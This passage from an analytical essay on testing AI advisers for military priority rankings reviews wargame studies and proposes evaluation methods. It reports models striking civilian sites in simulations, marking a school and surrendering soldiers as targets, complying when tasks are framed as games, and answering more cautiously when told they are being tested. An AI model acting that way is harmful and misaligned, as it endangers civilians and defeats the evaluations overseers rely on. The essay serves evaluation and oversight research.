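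A model may recognise a test without being told. Chupilkin cites research from 2024 showing that language models can recognise when a prompt resembles an evaluation, and a tidy scenario with five facts and a request for a number is a fair clue. Some models may therefore have treated the plain version as a test too. If so, 20.7 isn't the real-world figure either, and the true gap could be larger or smaller than 13 points.

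Messages in military exercises commonly carry a marking that identifies them as exercise traffic, so that nobody mistakes them for real orders. A model that reads the messages also sees this marking. When staff move the same tool to live operations, as the Air Force's list of uses for WarMatrix foresees, the marking disappears, and they are no longer using the tool in the setting where they learned to trust it. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether this change affects a priority ranking. It matters much less for a tool that stays in wargames, because exercises are its real use.

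### Civilian targets in simulated wars

Drinkall ran the same simulated air war in three settings, the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Copies of one model play six invented nations, which fight for 14 turns and may each take up to three actions per turn. Of the 30 available actions, 15 are strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian ones such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on bridges, ports and other sites with both military and civilian uses.

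The measures come from the law of war, which forbids attacks aimed at civilians and civilian sites. Drinkall counted such attacks across 90 runs, 30 for each of three models. Newer models have since replaced all three.

| Model | Civilian strikes per run | Runs with at least one | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | 67% | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About a third | 16.8 |
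| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | 17% | 14.8 |

A run allows at most 252 actions, so even Llama 3.1 aimed only a little over 1 percent of that number at civilian sites. A military staff would still be unlikely to accept an adviser that recommended bombing a hospital once in every hundred suggestions. Drinkall points out that the law binds people, not models. The counts therefore show how often a person who approved every action would break the law.

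The gap between 3.47 and 0.90 is statistically significant, but GPT-4o's strike count can't be reliably distinguished from either of the others. Region had no significant effect on civilian strikes. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept, and the evidence supports this for civilian strikes.

Strikes on dual-use sites, by contrast, didn't differ significantly between models but sometimes did between regions. Gemini 2.5 struck dual-use sites 82 percent more often in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and Llama 3.1 struck them 48 percent more often in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. Only the region in the opening description had changed, so this comparison is fairly close to an invariance test. Region could also have affected civilian strikes by too little to detect with ten runs for each model in each region. The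 results therefore don't show that an armed force can test a model in one theatre and use it in another.

The strikes also grew more harmful as the wars went on. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll based on three historical attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average expected toll per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall acknowledges that the estimates are rough, but the same ones apply to early and late turns. Wars between human players may escalate too, and the study had no human players for comparison. Still, a staff in a long exercise might consult the same conversation for hours, and a benchmark that uses each question only once would miss any such drift.

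The list of options could have inflated all these numbers. A list that is half strikes and includes "refugee camp" presents attacking one as a normal option, and Drinkall concedes that this may have encouraged aggression. But Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 had the same list, so it doesn't easily explain why Llama 3.1 chose such an attack almost four times as often.

### Targets in drone and satellite images

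Only one of these tests used images, and it also came closest to a priority ranking. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). In the first exercise, models marked targets in drone images, most of them computer-generated, of an invented battlefield in eastern Ukraine. In the second, they surveyed a battlefield and reported whether people were visible, and the simulation launched a strike each time they reported that people were. In the third, they marked and prioritised targets in real satellite images of Minab, Iran, where an American strike hit a school in February 2026.

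The models often selected civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. In the survey, most models continued after the images showed casualties, and many also marked the school. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, which was among the strongest models available, did so in 69 to 72 percent of trials.

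Vals AI states that it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of war or performance in real American military workflows, which limits what readers can conclude from the 69 to 72 percent. The school stands next to a military complex, and a model may have mistaken it for part of the complex. That would be a failure to read the image, which a labelled map might prevent. The model may also have recognised the school and marked it anyway, which would be a failure of priorities that a better map wouldn't fix.

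How often a model marks actual military buildings also matters. A model that marks 95 percent of them and 70 percent of schools can tell the two apart to some extent, though not nearly well enough, while one that marks 70 percent of both can't tell them apart at all. Having trained analysts mark the same images would also help, because a school may be hard for anyone to identify from above.

Vals AI mainly tested whether models would refuse to take part in an autonomous weapon system. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half the models identified targets at once, and almost all did when the testers described the task as a game. Refusal rates are important for assessing misuse, but they don't measure reliability. Armed forces that buy an adviser want it to answer, and a model that answers every question may still rank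 priorities well or badly.

That description is true of a wargame, so an adviser built for wargames will always work in a setting where its developers' safeguards may be weaker. How readily it cooperates there is a poor guide to how it will respond in a live headquarters. In Chupilkin's study, models became more restrained when told they were being tested, so a stated setting can shift answers in either direction. No single correction would therefore turn results from an exercise into a forecast for real operations.

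### Role-play or advice

A sceptic could object that most of these experiments test role-play. Drinkall's models play nations at war, and Chupilkin's play national leaders. A language model learns from histories, memoirs and thrillers, in which leaders who consider an invasion often go ahead with it. A model cast as such a leader may write what the character would plausibly do, but might give very different advice to a worried official.

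A small experiment by League and Dawson gives the objection some support. Their two nuclear-armed nations avoided war when the models set their own aims, both in the original game and after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When that side had the explicit objective of settling the border dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear strikes. League and Dawson compare their results with simulations by Kenneth Payne, in which 95 percent of games included tactical nuclear use. They suggest that a game's objectives may drive escalation more than anything built into the models. But they ran each version only a few times, and their games allowed free moves while Payne's used a menu, so they don't claim to know which difference mattered.

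The objection is strongest against averages. A willingness of 20.7 out of 100, or 3.47 civilian strikes per run, depends on the model's role, its menu of actions and its goal, all of which would be different for a staff officer's assistant. It is therefore wrong to quote these figures as the rate at which a real adviser would recommend war or an illegal strike.

This objection is weaker against comparisons in which the role stays the same. Chupilkin's models played national leaders with and without the extra sentence about being tested, so the role alone can't account for the 13-point drop, but it could contribute. The sentence may make a model respond less like a leader and more like an AI system under examination. The effect would then be smaller for a model acting as an adviser, because that role involves less acting. Repeating the experiment with the model as an adviser would settle this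 with little extra work.

Two of the studies also avoid most of the objection because they asked models for advice. In Shrivastava and colleagues' study, models wrote to the president as advisers, and in the nuclear benchmark, they had to recommend a course of action. Both studies found that answers varied even when the facts stayed the same. Shrivastava and colleagues also tried giving the model the final decision instead of an advisory role, but they changed the crisis and the country in the same set of prompts, so the effect of the role can't be separated from the effects of those changes.

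A deployed adviser usually has a role too. Its software may start every conversation by telling the model that it is an experienced intelligence officer, and Hogan and Brennen's wargame deliberately gives each AI assistant a persona. If the persona changes the ranking, then role-play is part of how the product works, and the armed force using it needs to know how much the ranking changes. In the island example, the officer would see the list with the bridge at the top but not the hidden instructions that gave the model its persona.

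## How to design the tests

Evaluators can take most of the design for testing whether list order, map colours or a hidden persona changes an AI adviser's rankings from published work, though nobody appears to have combined the parts for priority rankings on military maps. The closest complete example comes from medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice on 100 cases that physicians had sent to specialists and on 1,000 variants of those cases. Experts rated the possible actions, the researchers weighted errors by potential harm, and physicians then worked on the cases with and without AI.

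The general American guidance is AI 800-2, a draft that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2026. It covers three stages of automated benchmark testing for language models: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledges that such tests can't meet every evaluation objective. For instance, they can't show what an officer does with the advice. A second draft, AI 200-2, may suit a headquarters better because it is a method for organisations to build their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

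Some of the steps below follow published practice and others are proposals.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Fix the decision, user and goal | Government guidance |
| Write private scenarios and collect several expert ratings | Government guidance and medical research |
| Score each pair of entities by how many experts agree | Proposal |
| Make matched versions that should or should not change the answer | Published for text, charts and photographs; a proposal for military maps |
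| Repeat each version, with a same-input control | Published |
| Weight errors by harm and count protected entities separately | Published in medicine and for simulated wars |
| Compare with a text-only version and with people | Published |
| Compare with a rule-based program | Proposal |
| Grade written answers against a bounded checklist | Tested on wargame rulings; a proposal for advice |
| Combine several presentation changes at random | Proposal |
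| Test people with and without the aid | Published in medicine |
| Plant a few wrong rankings late in a session | Proposal |

### The decision, the user and the goal

The evaluator first describes one decision. On the island, a duty officer has ten minutes and one free company of engineers, and must decide where to send the company to keep the hospital road open for six hours. Since there is only one company, the main measure is whether the adviser ranks the right entity first.

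The description also limits what evaluators can conclude from the results. Sending engineers to the right place does not show that an adviser can choose targets to attack, a task in which a hospital should not be on the list at all. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring in advance and acknowledge what they leave out. This guide builds on AI 800-2 and comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments.

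Each test needs a goal precise enough to make an answer right or wrong. *ALIGN* (2025) used medical triage scenarios, which often have no single correct answer, and scored models against a stated value. In one example, a model told to give weight to moral merit prioritized a person who had tried to stop a thief over the thief. If the goal were to treat the worst injury first, the same choice could be a mistake. The experts who set the reference ranking therefore need to be given the goal in exactly the same words as the model.

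The evaluator should also choose the main measures before seeing any results. *IatroBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, did this by registering its analysis plan. If an evaluation has 20 independent measures, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about one will look significant by luck. Someone who picks the headline measure afterwards can choose one that makes the model look good or bad.

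### New scenarios and a record of disagreement

The scenarios should be new and private, so that no model can have seen them in training. NIST has started a programme that tests models on unseen data, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that it will begin with large vision-language models. Wu and colleagues released some of their cases and kept the rest private. When they had two models memorise the public cases, both scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones, so comparing the two scores can show whether a model has memorised the public cases.

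Realistic scenarios include missing context and distractions, which the medical cases kept from the original requests. Military evaluators could do something similar by adapting the records of old exercises, with new names, terrain and dates. They should keep obvious priorities and close calls in roughly the proportions that staff meet, because the choice of scenarios can change which system ranks first. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of AI agents vary with the sample of tasks and the mix of difficulty.

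For the reference ranking, Wu and colleagues collected an average of three expert ratings for each of 4,249 possible actions. A military panel could have five officers rank the entities separately before they discuss anything, with the evaluator keeping all five rankings. Let $q_{ij}$ be the share of officers who put entity $i$ above entity $j$. The adviser's agreement with the panel is then

$$A = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \text{ above } j} q_{ij}$$

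where the sum covers every pair in the order that the adviser gave it. Suppose the five officers rank the island's entities like this, using B for the bridge, C for the convoy, F for the fuel point and M for the mast: BCFM, CBFM, BCMF, BFCM and BFCM. An adviser that answers BCFM scores 0.87, the highest score possible with this panel. Swapping the convoy and the fuel point, on which the officers split three to two, lowers the score only to 0.83. Swapping the bridge and the convoy, on which they split four to one, lowers it to 0.77. Kendall's tau against a single agreed ranking would treat the two swaps alike.

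Errors in the reference answers especially distort measures of confidence. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that an AI agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the reference answer is wrong. When the Princeton researchers removed tasks with known grading errors, the agents' scores for predicting their own failures improved in almost every case. It is therefore worth having a second panel review disputed scenarios without knowing which answer came from the adviser. The panel should also recheck a sample of the scenarios where the adviser and the first panel agreed. Otherwise the evaluator would correct only the errors that had lowered the adviser's score.

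### Versions that should and should not change the answer

Using matched versions is an idea from software testing. A programmer who doesn't know the correct output for an input can still check how the output changes when the input does. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) applied this idea to language software, with invariance tests and sensitivity tests (which it calls *directional expectation tests*).

The evaluator can make five versions of each wargame scenario without changing the facts. The first shuffles the list of entities, the second gives them different arbitrary labels, the third changes icon colours that carry no meaning (such as grey to black), the fourth rewords the question, and the fifth redraws the map in another style with a matching legend. Two officers who don't know what the test is for should then check that nothing has disappeared or become hard to read. Wu and colleagues had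 physicians check that their variants didn't change the appropriate recommendation, and every model still did worse on them.

Another version changes a fact that decides the ranking. If the bridge has collapsed completely and no company could repair it in six hours, the engineers should probably go to the convoy. An adviser can move the convoy into first place, leave the bridge there, or put something else first, such as the mast. *Chartographer* (2026), a test of how models read charts, calls the last response a *noisy update*. A simple count of changed answers would give credit for a noisy update.

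*Chartographer* produced these versions with a program that altered the data behind a chart, redrew it and worked out the new answers, ten times for each original. Wargame software could also change a damage value and redraw the map. But a program can't work out what officers would want to do after the change, so the panel has to rank the altered scenarios as well.

Test items in which an image conflicts with a report need to come in mirrored pairs. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) matched every item whose image showed A and whose document claimed B with one whose image showed B and whose document claimed A. On the island, one item could have a fresh drone image of a cracked bridge and an old report that the bridge was intact, and the other a fresh image of an intact bridge and an old report of a crack. A model that always assumes damage gets one of these right without weighing the evidence,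 but it receives no credit if the evaluator requires both answers to be right.

In a final version, the evaluator removes the deciding fact. The correct response states that the evidence is insufficient and, ideally, names what is missing.

Testers should report results for paraphrased inputs separately from results for inputs whose meaning has changed. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives one figure for how much a model's score moves when a caption is paraphrased and others for how it responds when the meaning changes. Averaging these figures would let high stability under paraphrase offset poor sensitivity to changes in meaning.

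### Repeated runs

Each version has to run several times at the settings that staff will use. The draft AI 800-2 treats the number of repeats mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, according to Princeton University's comment, which argues for making repeats a basic requirement. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turn them into a consistency score. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat{p}_t$ of its runs on task $t$, its consistency on that task is

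$$(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

An adviser scores 1 if it puts the right entity first in all six runs, 0.44 if it does so in five, and 0 if it does so in three. It also scores 1 if it is wrong in all six, so the score means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

The same-input control needs as many runs as there are presentations, as in FACET-PROBE.

### What to score

The evaluator should measure agreement with the panel and the flip rate for first place, and also count entities that the adviser invents or leaves out, such as the landslide on the hospital road.

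A calibration test requires the adviser to give a confidence for each option it ranks first. If the adviser is well calibrated, about 90 percent of the answers it gives with about 90 percent confidence should be right. *The Illusion of Grounding* reports the share of answers that are wrong despite a confidence above 80 percent. This measure may be more useful to a staff, because an officer is least likely to check these answers.

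A model can look cautious by constantly asking for more evidence, so evaluators need to measure how often it answers "insufficient evidence" both when the deciding fact is missing and when it is present. Offering that answer may have little effect on its own. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) let four AI judges answer "not sure" about wargame moves, and none of them did so in 1,511 rulings.

Errors also need weights for harm. Rabanser and colleagues assign 0.25 to a minor violation of a rule, 0.5 to a medium one and 1 to a serious one, and define safety as

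$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

An adviser with minor violations in 20 percent of cases and one with serious violations in 5 percent of cases both score 0.95, though few commanders would regard them as equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average because an average can hide rare disasters. For the same reason, test results should show violations at each level of severity separately.

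Tests should count results for civilian and protected entities, such as hospitals, ambulances and wounded soldiers, separately. Drinkall counted civilian strikes separately and also recorded the highest expected death toll of any single strike in each simulated war, which an average over all strikes would dilute. When a ranking is for sending help, the serious error is to leave a hospital off or put it last, but when it is for an attack, the serious error is to include the hospital.

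Omissions can be more dangerous than bad advice. In Wu and colleagues' tests, they accounted for more than 80 percent of severe errors. *IatroBench* scored harmful advice and harmful omissions separately, and two models ranked differently on the two measures. GPT-5.2 averaged less harmful advice than Anthropic's Opus (0.09 against 0.16) but more harmful omissions (1.13 against 0.79).

### What to compare the adviser with

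A score of 82 percent could be excellent or useless, depending on how hard the scenarios are, so the test needs a comparison. The most informative one gives the same model the same facts in writing, with no image. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) allows this comparison because it pairs each of its 3,049 altered visual facts with a matching written statement. If the model does much better with text, it mainly struggles to read the image. If it does equally badly with text, making the map clearer won't help.

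A rule-based program needs two trials, one with correct column entries and one with entries read from the image by the vision-language model. The first trial measures how good the rule is, and the second measures how a combined system would perform.

Officers who were not on the panel should rank the same scenarios, from the same screen and in the same amount of time. How the model compares with these officers matters most to a commander, but suitable people are scarce. Dantas and colleagues describe the pool of Brazilian analysts with the necessary training and experience as extremely limited.

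It also helps to know what happens without any advice. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37 percent of cases, compared with 2.9 to 24.6 percent for the AI systems. For rankings, an equivalent baseline is the order in which the officer typed the entities. If the officer tends to type the most urgent one first, that order may be hard to beat.

### Who grades written answers

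A program can grade the ranking by matching names to a list of entities. Explanations and warnings are harder to grade, and evaluators increasingly have another AI model judge them. Epstein's October 2026 paper is the best evidence on how much that choice matters, because it uses wargamers' long-standing methods for adjudicating moves.

Epstein took 378 player actions from nine scripted games about an AI security incident. For each action, the player had stated the odds of success, and a 20-sided die decided the result. Under the *rigid* method, a rulebook converted those odds into the number the die had to reach. Under the *semi-rigid* method, an AI judge could adjust that number, giving reasons. Under the *free* method, the judge set the number itself. Epstein kept every die roll fixed, so only the rulings could change an outcome. In one case, a player claimed a 60 percent chance and rolled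 a 10, which succeeded under the rulebook but failed under a free ruling by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Judge, run again on the same actions | Outcomes changed, semi-rigid | Outcomes changed, free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Some of this difference is expected, since a judge that starts from a fixed number has less room to vary. But its size matters when measuring flip rates. If a free judge graded an adviser that always gave the same answer, a second round of grading could change the verdict on about one answer in seven, making the adviser look unstable.

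A panel of four AI judges passed 279 actions and the rulebook passed 271, but the two disagreed on 40 outcomes. The panel passed 24 actions that the rulebook failed and failed 16 that the rulebook passed, so comparing totals hid most of the differences. The degree of disagreement among the four judges did not predict which rulings would differ from the rulebook's.

Epstein had no correct answers to compare with, so the experiment can't show whether semi-rigid rulings are more accurate than free ones. No one has shown either that grading an adviser's written reasons works like judging moves in a game, as Epstein acknowledges. Until someone does, it would be sensible to have a program score everything it can and give an AI judge a checklist for the rest. One item might be whether the answer mentions the blood in the convoy. The judge could depart from the checklist only within stated limits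 and with a reason.

People then need to grade a representative sample of the same answers without seeing the AI's marks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers this one of the most important checks when grading becomes automatic. Epstein also proposes publishing how the grading worked, including the judge's settings, how often it grades the same answer differently, and how many graded items each conclusion depends on. One of the exercise's findings depended on only 15 rulings, and it changed whenever Epstein ran any of the judges a second time.

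### A worked evaluation

Suppose an armed force tests an adviser for the engineers' problem on 300 new scenarios. Each scenario has ten versions, and the adviser answers each version six times.

| Version | Number of versions | What should happen to first place |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | Match the panel |
| List order, labels, colours, wording or map style changed | 5 | Stay the same |
| Random combination of two or more of those changes | 1 | Stay the same |
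| Deciding fact changed | 1 | Change to the panel's new choice |
| Deciding fact removed | 1 | Give way to a report of insufficient evidence |
| Facts in writing, no image | 1 | Match the panel |

That makes 300 × 10 × 6 = 18,000 runs. At 30 seconds each, they would take 150 hours one after another, or less than a day with ten running at once. The experts would need far more time, 500 hours in total if five officers each spend ten minutes on every original and ten on every version with a changed fact.

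The six runs of the original also serve as the same-input control. The evaluator compares them with six answers, one from each presentation (the original and the five single changes). The results in the next table are invented.

| Measure | Adviser | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Right first place | 82% | Text only 91%, officers 84%, rule-based program 78% |
| First place varies across six presentations | 24% | Six identical inputs 9% |
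| Right first place with combined changes | 74% | Original 82% |
| Right new first place after a fact changes | 71% | No change 18%, noisy update 11% |
| Reports insufficient evidence when the fact is missing | 35% | When the fact is present 4% |
| Invents or omits an entity | 3% | Text only 1% |
| Wrong with confidence above 80% | 10% | All wrong answers 18% |
| Severe error about a protected entity, first run | 4 of 300 | Officers 3 of 300 |

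Judged by the first row alone, this adviser would look about as good as the officers. Giving it the facts in writing halves its errors, so the tool's builders should probably pass it the map's data directly. Changes in presentation add 15 points to the flip rate, well beyond the margin of error of about 6 points. The adviser's four-point lead over the rule-based program could easily be due to chance.

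The adviser also gives no warning in 65 percent of the cases where the deciding fact is missing, and more than half of its wrong answers come with high confidence. An officer therefore couldn't rely on it to flag its own weak rankings. Four severe errors in 300 are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, so the evaluation can't show whether the adviser makes severe errors more or less often than the officers.

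### How much 300 scenarios can show

Suppose instead that the adviser had made no severe errors at all. If its true error rate is $p$ and the scenarios are independent, the chance of 300 clean results is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence makes this chance 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

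An adviser that fails in 1 percent of scenarios still has about a one-in-twenty chance of completing a 300-scenario test without a failure. When a test produces no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of scenarios, so 300 scenarios give a limit of about 1 percent and 3,000 give about 0.1 percent. A single failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 percent.

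Repeated runs of the same scenario cannot replace new scenarios. Suppose an evaluator runs ten scenarios 30 times each and finds no severe errors in the 300 results. If the adviser always fails on some scenarios and never on others, the evaluator has really made only ten observations, and the true rate of severe errors could be as high as 26 percent.

For averages, the same problem appears in the variance. With $n$ scenarios and $m$ runs of each,

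$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between scenarios and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between runs of the same scenario. More runs reduce only the second term. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a guideline called AI 800-3, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A military staff nearly always cares about the wider population, because the next crisis won't be one of the 300 scenarios.

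Scores can vary between questions and between runs of the same question, and the balance differs by task. Models averaged about 83 percent both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid, but their scores varied more from question to question on the tables and more from run to run on the arguments. An evaluator can estimate both kinds of variation from a small pilot and then decide whether to add runs or scenarios.

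Matched versions are not independent either. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) tested several arrangements of the same pairs of objects but treated the questions as independent, and it acknowledges that this made its intervals too narrow. *The Illusion of Grounding* addresses this problem by resampling whole images. For a wargame, the evaluator would draw 300 scenarios at random from the original 300, allowing repeats and keeping all of a scenario's runs together, and then recalculate the result. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the result varies. If there are no errors, every resample also has none and the results show no variation, so the evaluator needs the formula for zero failures instead.

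Even 300 separately named scenarios may share a template, an author or terrain, so they could all fail to reveal the same fault. If the test has no night-time images, no formula can correct for that.

### The whole system and the people who use it

Testing a model through its API may give better results than staff will get. Wu and colleagues also tested a small set of cases by hand in the finished medical products. Wherever they had both results, the hand-tested product scored lower, though the tests' different dates could explain some of the gap. The final military evaluation should therefore use the same interface as staff, including its hidden instructions, image resizing and limit on how many entries fit on the screen.

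Presentation changes also occur together in practice. The five single changes in the worked example can form 26 combinations of two or more, and running all of them on every scenario would more than triple the cost. Assigning each scenario one combination at random would still test each combination about 11 times across the whole set. Changing all five at once in every scenario would be simpler, but opposing effects could then cancel out every time. The prompt should not reveal that it is a test, since that alone can change a model's answers.

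Tests should also include the people who will use the AI. Wu and colleagues randomised 101 physicians, who each worked on six cases: two with conventional resources, two with a chatbot and two with any tool they liked, in a balanced order. The physicians did better with AI than without it, but still scored below many of the AI systems working alone, partly because they left out good suggestions that the AI had made. Some didn't use the AI at all, even when they were supposed to have its help. The study needed results for both the AI alone and assisted physicians, because the first would have overestimated the benefit and the second would not have shown how much good advice went unused.

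The order of work also matters. Dantas and colleagues plan to have the same analysts write their target report first without the assistant and then again with it, so practice could explain any improvement, as it could in DASH 1.

For the engineers' problem, 24 officers could each rank entities in 20 different scenarios under a time limit, ten with the adviser and ten without. Half would start with the adviser. This gives 240 decisions in each condition. If officers are right about 80 percent of the time, the difference between the conditions would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points even if all the decisions were independent, so the trial could detect only a fairly large benefit.

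Measuring automation bias requires some bad advice, so the evaluator could plant one wrong ranking near the end of each officer's assisted session, after a run of sensible ones has had time to build trust. A trial with 24 officers would then give only 24 observations. If 12 officers accepted the bad ranking, the true rate could be anywhere from about 31 to 69 percent, but even the low end would show that officers don't reliably catch the model's mistakes.

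## How much evidence to require before use

The hypothetical adviser in the worked evaluation ranked the right entity first in 82 percent of scenarios, about as often as the officers did, but in 24 percent of scenarios its first choice varied when only the presentation changed. A teacher might reasonably use it in a seminar now, but a commander might reasonably refuse to use it for decisions about a real hospital, where a wrong ranking could do much more harm.

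A rough calculation shows how fast the required evidence grows with the stakes. Suppose the adviser gains a staff $g$ per use on average, but with probability $p$ it causes a severe error, costing $H$, that the staff would otherwise have avoided. Using it pays only if $pH < g$. A test of $n$ independent scenarios with no such error puts an upper limit of about $3/n$ on $p$, so the staff need

$$\frac{3}{n} < \frac{g}{H} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n > \frac{3H}{g}$$

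If the adviser saves a class five minutes per use and a severe error wastes an hour, about 40 test scenarios without a severe error are enough to justify using it. If a severe error does 1,000 times as much harm as a typical use does good, the staff need more than 3,000 such scenarios. If five officers each spent ten minutes ranking the priorities in every scenario, the reference rankings alone would take about 2,500 officer-hours.

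People disagree about who should choose $H$. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a critique of how AI developers assess risk, contrasts AI with nuclear systems, for which Cold War analyses established risk thresholds that society came to accept. No such agreement exists for AI, and the paper objects that AI companies and safety organisations have been setting the tolerances themselves. The law of war also limits this kind of calculation, because an attack aimed at civilians is illegal no matter how much time the adviser saves.

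### The demand for a safety case

A safety case is a structured, auditable argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without a safety case.

*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary benchmarks can't establish safety in open-ended games, where players describe their moves in ordinary language. A model in such a game may play a country, invent new branches of the scenario, decide what happens and summarise the lessons. Its text then determines both what an actor attempts and what happens in the simulation, so a mistake in either can end up in a plan. The argument doesn't depend on models being weak, since the paper describes them as approaching expert ability in planning.

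Matlin names five failure modes. The readings in the table are plausible interpretations of the names, with invented examples, and not Matlin's definitions.

| Failure mode | Possible reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision laundering | A human or model choice comes to look like an independent finding | The officer types the bridge first, the model ranks it first, and the brigade cites the "AI analysis" |
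| Adjudication opacity | Nobody can establish why a move succeeded | The model rules that the convoy got through and gives a vague reason |
| Role collapse | The model stops representing the actor assigned to it | The enemy commander starts reasoning like a cautious adviser |
| Escalation through adjudication | Rulings make the conflict worse, whatever the players intended | A warning shot sinks a ferry |
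| Failure of strategic imagination | The model never tries what a real opponent might | The enemy attacks the road every time and never the hospital's water supply |

Decision laundering is the most important risk for a priority ranking, because the model acts as an adviser and doesn't play the enemy or decide what happens. It can occur even when nobody means to mislead.

A safety case for the island adviser could use a method that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute recommends for AI systems (SEI, 2026). The method starts with the losses to prevent and works back to their causes. Here, the loss is wounded people dying because they can't reach the hospital. The hazard is a closed road with no engineers working on it, and the unsafe action is sending the engineers to the radio mast. Analysts then look for scenarios that would lead to that action, such as a blurred damage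 symbol combined with an officer too busy to check it, and add a fix for each one. In contrast, SEI found that *red teaming* of generative AI, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, tends to focus on the model and lacks a connection to real-world harm.

One good reply to Matlin is that human wargames have informed plans for generations without a safety case, although they are neither reproducible nor predictive. It seems odd to require an audit when a model joins a game but not when an officer runs it. The best answer is probably that one model can repeat the same mistake everywhere. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) calls this *algorithmic monoculture*, in which shared models reduce the variety of thinking that would catch what the models miss. If five staffs each have an independent 20 percent chance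 of overlooking a threat, all five overlook it about 3 times in 10,000. If all five follow the same model, which overlooks it 20 percent of the time, all five overlook it one time in five. Human staffs trained at the same college aren't fully independent either, so the real difference would be smaller.

Safety cases can also become a formality. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of how researchers use safety cases for advanced AI, cites Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report on the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. People would be tempted to assume the same of an AI adviser with a long and apparently untroubled record in wargames. A useful safety case therefore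 needs an auditor with the time to examine it and the authority to reject it.

### Who carries the burden of proof

Shoker and Dorsey base their argument on the law of war, which requires an armed force to distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions and avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. An AI adviser influences all three judgements. Whether people can still make them properly depends on the model, its data and display, the operators, the command structure and the pace of work. Testing the model alone can't establish this, so states should have to show before deployment that the whole arrangement can operate lawfully. Companies should give states the information they need to do this, and independent bodies should be able to audit both the technology and how people use it.

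The premise about existing tests has some support. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) built the *ARMOR 2025* benchmark from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the American military's ethics regulation because existing safety benchmarks concentrated on general social risks. They report critical gaps in how models follow these rules. However, passing *ARMOR 2025* would show only that a model can answer questions about the law, and the model could still misread a hospital symbol and apply the law correctly to the wrong building.

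A defender of faster adoption could reply that nobody requires this kind of proof from staff working without an AI adviser. If those staff put more civilians at risk than staff with an adviser do, waiting for proof leads to more deaths. Shoker and Dorsey point out that the legal standard for an attacker can rise when technology makes extra precautions feasible. A state with a tool that reliably finds hospitals may therefore be obliged to use it, but showing that the tool is reliable also takes evidence. The fairest test compares the number of severe errors made by staff with the adviser and staff without it.

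*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) questions whether having a person approve each decision is enough protection. The usual example of such a person is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that an apparent American missile launch was a false alarm. His example is encouraging only if other officers also have some reason to doubt what their screens show. An officer who sees only a ranked list has much less information for judging whether it is wrong, so a trial of human oversight should measure how often officers catch planted errors.

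### Doubts about commercial models

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) goes beyond asking for tests and concludes that it may be necessary to insulate military AI and personal data from commercial foundation models. It covers intelligence, surveillance and targeting. Ranking four sites for engineers may use the same drone images and model, even though it isn't targeting.

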